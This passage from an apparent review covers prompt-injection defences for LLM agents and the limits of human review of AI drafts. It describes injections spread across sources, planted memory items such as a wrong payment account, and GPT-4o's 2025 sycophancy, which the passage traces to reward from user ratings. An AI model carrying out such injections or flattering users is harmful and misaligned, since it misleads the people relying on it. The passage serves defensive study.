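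The buffer did best, but it's unclear why, because the judge that read it also had a different prompt. The attack scenarios are listed with 22 to 40 messages each, which would all seem to fit into the buffer's 50 entries. The test was small and used one model family, and the buffer is the paper's own proposal.

A judge that reads the messages together can also be attacked, because messages that are harmless individually can combine in the log into an instruction to the judge. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites the same objection to LLM detectors in general, which tend to follow instructions just like the models they protect.

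### Scoring sources by mutual agreement

A different approach is to ask which sources deserve a place in the summary at all. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, score each source by how well it agrees with the others. Their method has four steps:

1. A program splits the sources into two groups at random. A model writes a draft summary of each group and breaks it into single claims.
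2. A model records whether each source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim from the other group's draft. No source can influence the claims that decide its own score.
3. The program scores each source by its agreement with the others.
4. It drops the sources that score below a threshold, and a model writes the final summary from the rest.

Simple agreement would reward sources that always give the same answer. The score therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur anyway. For source i, another source j and three different claims k, l and m:

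score = [i and j agree on k] − [i's answer on l matches j's answer on m]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it isn't, and the program averages over claims and other sources. A source that contradicts everything matches another source about as often on different claims as on the same one, so its average is close to 0. Jiang and colleagues added four such sources to one test. A simple majority score ranked them highly, while their own method scored them near zero.

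In the main tests, each question came with seven sources: four reliable, one correct but thin, one deceptive and one containing an injection. An ordinary summary answered 25.1% of questions correctly in one collection and 15.6% in another. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported raised accuracy to about 38% in both, and source scoring raised it to 72.3% and 77.1%. Source scoring cost about $0.07 per question, so 1,000 similar briefings a week would cost $70.

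The tests favoured a method that rewards agreement, because the four reliable sources were paraphrases of the same reference answer. Real sources overlap less. If only the filing mentions a lawsuit, that fact adds nothing to the filing's score, and a source made up mostly of such facts could fall below the threshold. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that sources make errors independently, which fails when one company writes several of them.

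A spread injection poses a more basic difficulty because the method scores factual claims, and a request to follow a style note isn't one. If the press release and the email state the company's results correctly, they will agree with the filing, and the method will keep them.

### Labelling text by origin

An origin label records where text came from, and rules can limit what untrusted text may cause. This works even if the system doesn't recognise an injection. If a model combines two untrusted documents into one note, the note is also untrusted, even if each document looked harmless.

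In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such labels. Six current models each worked as an office assistant with a memory that lasted over 60 sessions. Outside documents contained 150 planted items per model, such as a wrong payment account, and later requests depended on the same details. In one condition, the model only saw the labels. In another, the surrounding software enforced them, so an untrusted memory couldn't start an action such as a payment unless the user confirmed it.

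| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests completed without the user, labels shown, no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 75% |

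Showing the labels was nearly enough to stop the attacks on four models, but clearly not on Llama and GPT-6.1 Terra. With enforcement, attacks succeeded only when a simulated user wrongly approved a confirmation request.

With enforcement and no attacker, each of the six models completed 86% of requests without involving the user, compared with 89% to 100% without any defence. The figure is the same for all six because Motwani built the test so that 15 of the 105 requests in each run were the first to rely on a detail from an outside document, and each of those required one exchange with the user. In practice, the number of exchanges would depend on how many different outside facts an assistant needs.

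Showing the labels without enforcing them hampered the cautious models more than enforcement did. When the memory system merged a user's answer with older untrusted notes, the result became untrusted, so the model asked again. About half of Gemini's questions to the user were about something the user had already supplied. Enforcement avoided this by keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate.

Labels also help with repair. After Motwani withdrew the documents that contained planted items, none of the saved items remained in the labelled memories, but most remained in the unlabelled ones because nothing recorded where they had come from.

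Each planted item contained a whole injection, and its wording didn't adapt to the defence. It follows from the rules that labels would work equally well against an injection spread over several sources, but Motwani didn't test this. Labels also have to be correct to begin with. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that systems usually trust whatever the user types, so a user who pastes in an untrusted email gives it a trusted label.

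### Keeping untrusted text away from the choice of actions

Some systems fix the allowed actions before any model reads untrusted text. In CaMeL, for example, one model plans the work from the user's request alone, another processes the documents, and a program checks every action against security rules. An email can then supply an amount or a date, but an injected instruction can't add a step to the plan, whether it sits in one source or is split across several.

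Chang and colleagues tested CaMeL and other defences on 40 office tasks, using new attacks that tried to change the content of an action or answer rather than add actions. None of these attacks was spread over several inputs. Seven of the 40 attacks succeeded with no defence, three with PromptArmor, which uses an LLM to remove injected instructions, three with a small trained detector, and one with CaMeL. Under attack, CaMeL completed 27.5% of the users' tasks, compared with 40% for the detector and 90% for PromptArmor. With so few attacks, the differences in protection are uncertain, but the differences in task completion are large.

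The loss comes from tasks in which the right next step depends on what a document contains. According to *APEX* (2026), systems with a fixed plan must either refuse a legitimate change of plan or judge it using text that the attacker may have shaped. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most defences can't support such tasks, and that 33 of the 41 it examined need extra computation.

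Lighter restrictions may interfere less with ordinary tasks. *LivePI* (2026) reports that a defence that added seven custom rules to the built-in ones stopped every attack in its tests, with little effect on those tasks. But the rules were written for the environments used in the tests, and there is still no standard independent test in which attackers know the defence and adapt to it.

Another option is to let the model propose an action and then check which text prompted it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one piece of the input at a time and measure how much less likely the action becomes. For an action Y, an input C and a piece X:

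influence of X = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

In a defence tested by Kim and colleagues, if a document has more influence on the agent's decision than the user's request, another model cleans the document and the agent decides again. Against an attacker who adapted to the conversation, this cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 71.0% of tasks instead of 73.6% and took 38% longer. Kim and colleagues warn that an attacker could spread the influence over several pieces, which might weaken the signal from each. They list fragmented attacks among the cases they evaluated, but advise against relying on this defence alone.

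None of these restrictions would have protected the briefing about the refinancing, because the model only did what the operator had asked, which was to write a briefing, and the injection changed its content. Origin labels don't help much either, because every source in the bundle comes from outside and the model has to use them all. The operator could instead use a separate model call to list the important facts in the filing, without showing it the press release or the email. Fox and colleagues did something similar with medical transcripts. Unless part of the injection is in the filing itself, the injection can't remove the lenders' conditions from that list, so a judge can check whether the briefing includes them.

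## Which wrong facts, figures and omissions do human reviewers catch?

The briefings that pass every automated check go to a human reviewer, who has the draft, limited time and perhaps the filing. These briefings include the one that lists revenue of $408 million, the one that omits the lawsuit and the one that omits the lenders' conditions.

Researchers measure what reviewers catch in two ways. Some plant errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. This gives a known total, but the task is artificial. Others compare a model's draft with the version a person approved and count how many of the draft's errors remain. This shows real work, but the total includes only the errors the researchers found. Nearly all the published figures here come from medicine, where a clinician usually has to approve a draft before it enters a patient's record.

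### Replies to patients

Many doctors now receive LLM-drafted replies to patient messages, and Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in some of these drafts. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area each read 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and edited the replies before "sending" them (PcMED Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Four replies contained an error (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). One misspelled the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

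Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. Since 65% to 75% missed the error, another 20% to 40% must have edited the draft but left the error in. An operator who treats edits as a sign of careful review would count those physicians as careful.

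Physicians missed the blood clot and the ketoacidosis even though the signs were in the patients' short messages and the physicians had the training to recognise them. It is harder for a reviewer to find one lawsuit in a long filing.

The sample is small, so the catch rates are imprecise. If 5 of 20 physicians catch an error, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47%, and for 7 of 20 the range is 18% to 57%. The task was also a simulation, and physicians may take more care with a real patient, or less at the end of a long day.

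### Inventions and abbreviations in discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 children in a paediatric emergency department to one of two kinds of discharge document. Staff assembled one kind from standard templates, and an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers drafted the other. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those drafts before signing them.

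The clinicians removed 18 of the 22 additions in the drafts that nothing in the record supported (82%, 95% range 61% to 93%). They corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (27%, 95% range 13% to 48%). Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but the ranges assume that the errors were independent, and the model may have got the same abbreviation wrong several times.

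The gap probably arises because an invented statement describes something the clinician doesn't remember happening, while a wrong expansion puts a real medical term where a medical term belongs. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. To notice the error, a reader has to stop at a phrase that looks normal and recall what the shorthand meant. The $408 million is a similar error, because it is the right kind of figure in the right place. Reviewers may therefore treat small numerical errors more like wrong expansions than like inventions, though the trial didn't test this.

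The errors that remained in the final records did little visible harm. The researchers rated no discrepancy in the 117 records as seriously consequential, and families understood the two kinds of document equally well. Some clinicians may have noticed a wrong expansion and left it because it didn't matter. The trial covered one department and didn't follow the children's health after discharge.

Yesil concludes that monitoring requires an operator to compare the model's draft with the approved version and look for errors that survived. Here, 83% of the drafts had edits, which would have suggested thorough review.

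### Wrong figures, with and without the recording

The best evidence that human review works comes from speech recognition, which hospitals used for dictated notes long before LLMs. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 physicians through three stages. Software turned the dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the physician reviewed and signed it. For comparison, the researchers transcribed each recording themselves, playing the audio repeatedly and at different speeds.

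An error counted as clinically significant if it could change how a reader interpreted the note. The share of notes with at least one such error fell from 63.6% to 14.7% after the transcriptionist's edit, and to 7.8% after the physician signed the note. The table gives the number of errors left after each stage.

| Type of error | Software | Transcriptionist | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
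| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Wrong numbers | 214 | 12 | 10 |
| Missing words | 2,829 | 174 | 133 |
| Added words | 2,200 | 99 | 81 |
| Errors in medication names and doses | 186 | 15 | 6 |

The types overlap, since a wrong dose is an error in both a number and a medication.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI in clinical documentation, cites a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% in the share of notes with a clinically significant error as evidence for human review. It cites the fall in a passage on how clinicians edit and approve drafts, but most of the fall came before that step. The number of notes with such an error dropped by 121, and 106 of that drop came after the transcriptionists' work and before the clinicians' review.

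The difference is even larger for figures. The transcriptionists' edits reduced the number of wrong figures by 94%, from 214 to 12, and the physicians' review reduced it only to 10. In one error, the software gave a 17-year-old patient's age as 70, which reads normally but is obvious to someone listening to the recording.

Physicians received only the errors that a professional had already missed, which were probably the hardest ones, so it would be unfair to call them poor proofreaders. They did better on the errors that mattered most, removing half of the clinically significant ones and 9 of the 15 medication errors. But half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature, so many physicians who checked the text were relying on memories about a day old, and some may not have checked it at all. Where a word was inaudible, the transcriptionist left a visible blank for the physician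 to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained a blank, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant.

Speech recognition errors are also easier to see than most LLM errors. In one note, "follow up in 3 to 5 d" became "neck veins are evaluated", and in another "serial" became "cereal". A reader can spot many such errors without the recording. LLMs seldom write nonsense of this kind, so reviewers may do worse on an LLM draft than the physicians did on these notes. Comparing a note with the recording catches both plausible and implausible errors.

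For the briefing service, a reviewer who looks up every figure in the filing is closest to the transcriptionist, while one who reads the draft for sense is closer to the signing physician. Panda altered figures by known amounts to test automated checks. None of these studies did the same, so they don't show whether people catch a 20% error more often than a 2% one.

### Omissions

Researchers disagree about whether people find omissions harder to catch than wrong statements. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be particularly difficult because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Fox and colleagues found that their LLM judges were far worse at catching omissions than added or altered content, but they think people don't share this weakness. They base this on Biro's experiment, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error. That experiment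 used four flawed drafts and 20 readers, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

Zhou and colleagues' counts allow a much larger comparison, but only for single words and short phrases. The transcriptionists' edits reduced missing words by 94% and added words by 96%. The physicians' review then reduced the remaining missing words by 24% and the remaining added words by 18%. Neither group did clearly worse with missing words than with added ones.

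However, a missing word often makes the sentence around it visibly wrong. When the sentence still reads normally, reviewers have little to alert them to the omission. One physician prescribed the painkiller oxycodone every four hours as needed, and the software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed". The result read as a normal instruction to take the drug every four hours, and neither review caught the error.

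Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words in reports, with an average of 61.8%. A reader could detect these omissions from the report alone. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* also compared a model with twelve radiologists, on Chinese reports, and gives results by seniority. Two residents caught 51.6% and 53.1% of errors, while more senior radiologists caught 68.8% to 93.8%. The two sets of figures probably come from the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. The range is still useful to an operator because few individual reviewers may perform close to the average.

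Reviewers need the source to notice that a whole fact is missing. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags likely omissions and invented statements in medical summaries, and includes a study of three clinicians. With the source document beside the summary, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions, which Fox and colleagues call an optimistic upper limit. The clinicians marked an average of 33 sentences per review, so they did more than pick out a few obvious gaps. If reviewers did equally well on company briefings, they would still miss about half of the omitted lawsuits, even with the filing open.

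Judging an omission also requires the whole output. In a validation exercise by Fox and colleagues, a physician decided whether ten claimed omissions were real, but eight of the items showed only part of the clinical note. The physician declined to answer two of them, explaining in one comment that it was impossible to judge without seeing more of the note because the fact could have been elsewhere in it. Fox and colleagues found no published figure for how often people notice that a fact is missing from its proper section when it appears in another.

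Reviewers may also remove information. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on an experiment in South Korea in which six emergency physicians edited LLM drafts of discharge notes for 50 patient cases. Assessors rated the edited notes 4.23 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.34 for the unedited drafts, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. The physicians may have cut details they considered unnecessary. The edited notes were still rated more complete than notes the physicians wrote themselves, which scored 4.03. An operator who checks for omissions before human review could therefore miss those that reviewers introduce.

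### Catch rates by type of error

The review article *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which radiologists checked 200 reports containing planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending radiologists and residents caught 80.0%.

| Error | Reviewers | Share caught | Study |
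|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement or missing warning in a reply to a patient | 20 physicians with the patient's message | 25% to 35% for each error | Biro and colleagues |
| Unsupported addition to a discharge summary | Emergency clinicians | 82% | Yesil |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | Emergency clinicians | 27% | Yesil |
| Wrong number in a dictated note | Transcriptionists with the recording | 94% | Zhou and colleagues |
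| Wrong number left by the transcriptionist | Physicians signing their own notes | 17% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Fact missing from a medical summary | Three clinicians with the source | 50.4% | *CARE* |
| Word missing from a radiology report | Twelve radiologists | 42% to 92% | Shen and colleagues |
| Mixed errors in radiology reports | Senior radiologists | 89.3% | Gertz and colleagues |
| Mixed errors in radiology reports | Attending radiologists and residents | 80.0% | Gertz and colleagues |

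The third column can't be used to rank types of error, because the tasks differ in difficulty, in what the reviewer could consult, and in whether the reviewer was proofreading or doing ordinary work. The paediatric trial does support a direct comparison between two types, because the same clinicians saw both in the same drafts. The figures from Zhou and colleagues are net changes, so a reviewer who fixed three wrong numbers and introduced one would appear to have fixed two.

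The table also lacks false-alarm rates, because most of these studies didn't report them for people. A reviewer could catch every error by objecting to everything, as several of Panda's LLM judges did. False alarms were rare in one study, *RadMatch* (2026), which describes a method for scoring radiology reports. Four radiologists marked errors in test reports without knowing how many the researchers had planted. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they marked three errors in total.

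The same radiologists marked fewer errors than the researchers had planted, at least in the reports with the most errors. They marked an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports that contained three or four, and 4.2 in reports that contained five to seven. If every mark matched a planted error, they caught between 60% and 84% of the errors in the second group. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant. In ordinary work, reviewers may leave such errors uncorrected even when they notice them.

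Some tests combine caught errors and false alarms in a single score. Fox and colleagues cite results from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts, each with one wrong statement or none. Two physicians judged whether each text had an error, and one was right 81% of the time and the other 69%. These scores don't show how many errors each physician caught, because they also count correct verdicts on error-free texts.

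The number of errors found depends on who is checking. Fox and colleagues describe a five-country study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed errors, the program may have raised false alarms, or both. In another study, ten clinicians judged whether an LLM judge's warnings were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Zhou and colleagues had two people mark errors, and each missed about 22% of the errors the other found, although most disagreements were over minor changes to ordinary words.

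### Trust in a draft that is usually right

Automation bias is a tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it. Biro and colleagues consider it a likely cause of their result. Of their physicians, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe. The researchers argue that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less watchful for the few bad ones.

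Interviews with doctors make this plausible. In *Implementation Evaluation of an AI Scribing Tool in the Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians described a policy of "trust but verify", but some admitted they probably trusted their AI scribe more than they should. One assumed that the scribe had accurately recorded consultations in languages the physician didn't speak, and couldn't have checked those notes however carefully they read them.

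Biro's experiment can't show that automation caused physicians to miss the errors, because it had no comparison group. They might have missed the ketoacidosis just as often if they had written the reply themselves or believed a colleague had drafted it. To test whether automation was the cause, researchers would have to give different groups the same flawed text and vary only its stated author.

The clinicians in *CARE* did take part in a randomised comparison, though of a different kind of reliance. The tool showed its warnings for a random selection of documents and showed none for the rest. The clinicians kept looking for omissions of their own when they had the warnings, and they didn't accept every warning. All three marked more true omissions with the warnings, while the number of sentences they marked stayed about the same, at 33.6 per review compared with 33.2. They marked only 52.2%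 of the sentences that the tool had flagged.

This is weak evidence against automation bias in the review of drafts. Accepting a draft takes no effort, unlike accepting a warning, so people who resist warnings may still accept drafts. Three clinicians are also too few to represent a profession, and the researchers call their findings preliminary. Their main measure favours the tool, since it counts an omission as found whenever the tool displayed it, even if the clinician ignored the warning. The increase in the clinicians' own marks is more convincing.

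### Errors that seldom appear

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people in visual search experiments miss a target more often when it seldom appears, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Checking a document is a different task, but it has a similar problem, because a reviewer who has found no errors in fifty briefings has good reason to expect none in the next one.

The effect is unlikely to be the main reason for Biro's result, because errors weren't rare in that experiment. Four of the 18 drafts (22%) were flawed. Physicians who see flawed drafts less often could do worse.

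Automated checks reduce the share of texts with errors that reviewers see. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 briefings contained an error (10%), compared with 33 of the 870 that the LLM judge didn't flag (3.8%). If reviewers caught 30% of those 33, roughly the rate in Biro's experiment, about 23 faulty briefings would still reach clients.

The dictated notes went through a similar sequence. The transcriptionists started with an average of 38 errors per note and removed 94% of them. The physicians started with about two per note and removed 29%. The errors' rarity may explain some of the drop in the removal rate, but the physicians also had harder errors and didn't work from the recording. Nobody randomly varied the number of errors, so the study can't separate these causes. Whichever cause dominates, a catch rate measured on unfiltered drafts probably overstates what the same people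 will catch after an automated check has removed the easy errors.

### Fluency, structure and citations

Reviewers who can't verify every claim may judge a text by how it looks. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a study of AI in clinical documentation, points out that LLM output is fluent whether or not it is correct. In human writing, a garbled sentence or a missing reference can be a sign of careless work elsewhere, but these signs are much less informative in LLM output because an LLM can surround a false claim with polished prose and a full set of references.

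In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several anonymised LLMs over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues, including fluent language, orderly structure and plausible-looking citations, and they accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also confused criteria. For example, they often failed to separate whether an answer was correct from whether it was relevant or its claims were supported.

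A review form may ask for separate accuracy and completeness scores, but if reviewers confuse the criteria and base both scores on one general impression, the second adds little information. General impressions have less influence on a task with a definite answer, such as copying the revenue figure from the filing next to the figure in the draft.

The experiment doesn't establish how much each cue matters. Oliveira and colleagues changed the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the evaluators' greater reliance on appearance could have come from harder questions, different forms or fatigue. A direct test would show two groups the same false claim and add a citation for only one group. A similar test could vary an answer's length or formality while keeping its errors the same.

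False claims can be published with citations attached, as happened in the KPMG report on AI agents. A reviewer who checked only that each source existed would have approved many of the report's faulty citations. To find the false claim about household appliances, someone had to open the cited press release and compare it with what the report said.

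## Do people notice changes of tone and injected instructions?

A reviewer who doubts the $408 million figure can check it against the filing. The change from "steady" to "strong" and the instruction split between a press release and an email are harder to check. Every affected briefing reads well, and a favorable adjective or missing detail in any one of them could be an ordinary editorial choice.

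### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

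Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations on stored test questions generally looked good, and ratings and usage from a small number of users suggested that they liked the new model. Internal experts also spent time with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some had concerns about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured.

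The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It went ahead because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

User ratings were a poor check for sycophancy because they had probably helped to cause it. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. If people reward agreement during training, they will probably reward it again in a user test.

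The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it added plans to test for sycophancy before release and to offer users an optional early testing phase. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user tests looked good.

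The software developer Simon Willison wrote the same day that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and user tests overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). That is fair in hindsight, but one case can't show how much weight testers' impressions deserve. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, and it hasn't reported how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease would be weak evidence of a problem with this one.

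The case does show that the testers' impressions had no agreed weight, so positive numbers could easily outweigh them. An operator could avoid this by turning the impressions into numbers too. For example, the old and new versions of the system could each write a briefing from the same sources, for 20 sets of sources. A reviewer could then say which briefing in each pair is warmer, without knowing which is new. If the versions don't differ in warmth, there is only about a 2% chance that the reviewer will pick the new one 15 or more times. The operator can decide before the test what result would stop the release.

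### Approving text that states one's own opinion

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested people who had good reason to notice a change of tone, because the text was supposed to express their own views. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults to write a paragraph about each of three political proposals. A model then wrote a version using the person's paragraph, their bullet points or only a rating of how strongly they agreed. The writers had to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

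The writers edited only 23% of the model's paragraphs, and mostly made small changes. Other people then rated both versions without knowing that AI was involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted versions made writers seem 9.6 points more optimistic, 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more politically extreme. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them seem more extreme.

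Warning writers did not reliably change how often they edited. In a second experiment with 669 writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and had to acknowledge it before editing. They edited about as rarely as writers who saw no notice.

Some of the shifts may have been improvements. Writers preferred the AI version to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. A person who writes hesitantly may be more certain than their paragraph suggests. The stakes were also low, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that people might check more carefully when their job depends on the text.

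A further experiment suggests that reviewers can prefer drafts whose tone is less accurate. The researchers generated several versions of each paragraph and used trained models to pick the one closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the shift towards extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers then preferred the AI version only 48.8% of the time, down from 58.9%. An operator who chooses a prompt or a model by asking reviewers which drafts they like could therefore pick one that produces a larger shift.

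### Readers who see only the altered text

Readers may miss small changes of wording. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), OpenAI's o3-mini replaced words in left-leaning opinion articles from the American broadcaster MSNBC to make them more acceptable to conservatives. Conservative readers responded to the reworded articles much as they did to the originals. But when o3-mini simulated readers with the same backgrounds and attitudes, it rated the reworded articles as less biased and more trustworthy. Simulated readers are therefore a poor guide to what real readers will notice.

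Readers can sense large changes more easily, even without the original. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment with a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Readers rated the original 6.46 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, while other readers rated a version from step 101 of a chain of AI retellings 4.46. The two groups supported hosting the speaker almost equally, but those who read the retold version were less confident in their view.

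Slanted text can also change people's opinions without their noticing the slant. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an AI assistant suggested slanted completions as participants wrote. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, although most were unaware of its bias or its influence. Because they were writing with the assistant, the result may not apply to people who only read a finished briefing.

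Röttger and colleagues did test people who only read the paragraphs. Across 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The advantage was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, with no detectable advantage when it had changed this only a little.

Altered summaries may also affect purchases. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues extended their earlier work on sentiment in summaries with an experiment on people. The 70 participants said they would buy a product 84% of the time after reading an LLM's summary of a review and 52% after reading the review itself, according to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*. UC San Diego's announcement, *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence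 Users?*, describes this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

Tone may not be the only cause of that gap, because a summary can also leave out complaints. Summaries also don't always favour the product. In the earlier version of the study, Alessa and colleagues found that the most common change in summaries of product reviews was from positive to neutral.

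### One output or many

The ratings from Röttger's study show how little a reviewer can learn about a shift from a single text. Ratings of the writers' confidence had a standard deviation of 24.1 for human paragraphs and 20.5 for AI-assisted ones, and the averages differed by 7.8. If the ratings were normally distributed, the chance that a random AI-assisted paragraph would get a higher rating than a random human one would be

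Φ(7.8 / √(24.1² + 20.5²)) ≈ Φ(0.25) ≈ 0.60

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A guess would be right half the time. The researchers could measure the shift precisely only because they had thousands of paragraphs and nearly three million ratings.

A reviewer who reads briefings every week has more of them to compare, but may get used to a gradual change. OpenAI's testers had an easier task, because they could compare a new model with one they knew well. None of these experiments followed reviewers through a change that took months, so they don't show whether regular readers would notice one.

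### People who work with manipulated agents

An injected instruction might be easier to notice than a change of tone if it makes an AI system do something odd. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with 303 people, nearly all regular AI users. Each person did three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering emails. The researchers had manipulated what the agents read, remembered or used, using injected instructions in five of the nine tasks. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable.

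When participants saw only a general notice at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% correctly described the attack. The share who noticed something was 20.0% when a reminder accompanied every response and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the task.

The alert appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, so something had to have already detected a problem. An injection that has passed every automated check won't trigger an alert, so the 8.6% is the more relevant figure for the briefing service. The comparison between warnings is uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes, one with about 100 people in each group and another with 183, 60 and 60.

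Alerts helped most when people could check the output easily. They raised the share who noticed a problem from 9.8% to 50% in a web search task and from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter. Travel bookings and email took more work to check, and the share rose to only 15% for each, from 7.9% for travel bookings and 9.3% for email.

People can sometimes prevent harm without recognising its cause. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied web pages with 16 kinds of manipulative design, such as consent boxes ticked in advance. People who supervised an agent avoided the manipulation more often than people who used the pages alone for ten kinds, equally often for four and less often for two. Yet supervisors reported noticing no manipulation 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people working alone. Many stopped the agent when it did something they didn't expect,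 and several looked only at the options it had chosen. The groups were small, so these differences are rough.

Faults with no visible sign are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short programs with a coding agent and planted errors in some of the agent's code. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 errors (39%) that passed the checks available to them, although the researchers had told them these checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, participants rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

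A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had failed its checks, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden error. These numbers are small, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. However, they improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. Practice may explain some of that gain, but telling reviewers what they missed takes little effort and is worth trying.

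### How often users approve an agent's actions

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which gives a person a chance to stop an injected instruction from causing harm. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. A plan shows where the work is heading, while a permission request covers a single step, though users may also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

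A high approval rate doesn't show that users miss dangerous requests. If fewer than 3% of requests were dangerous, users could reject every one of them and still approve 97% of the total.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands (13.6%). They rejected about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

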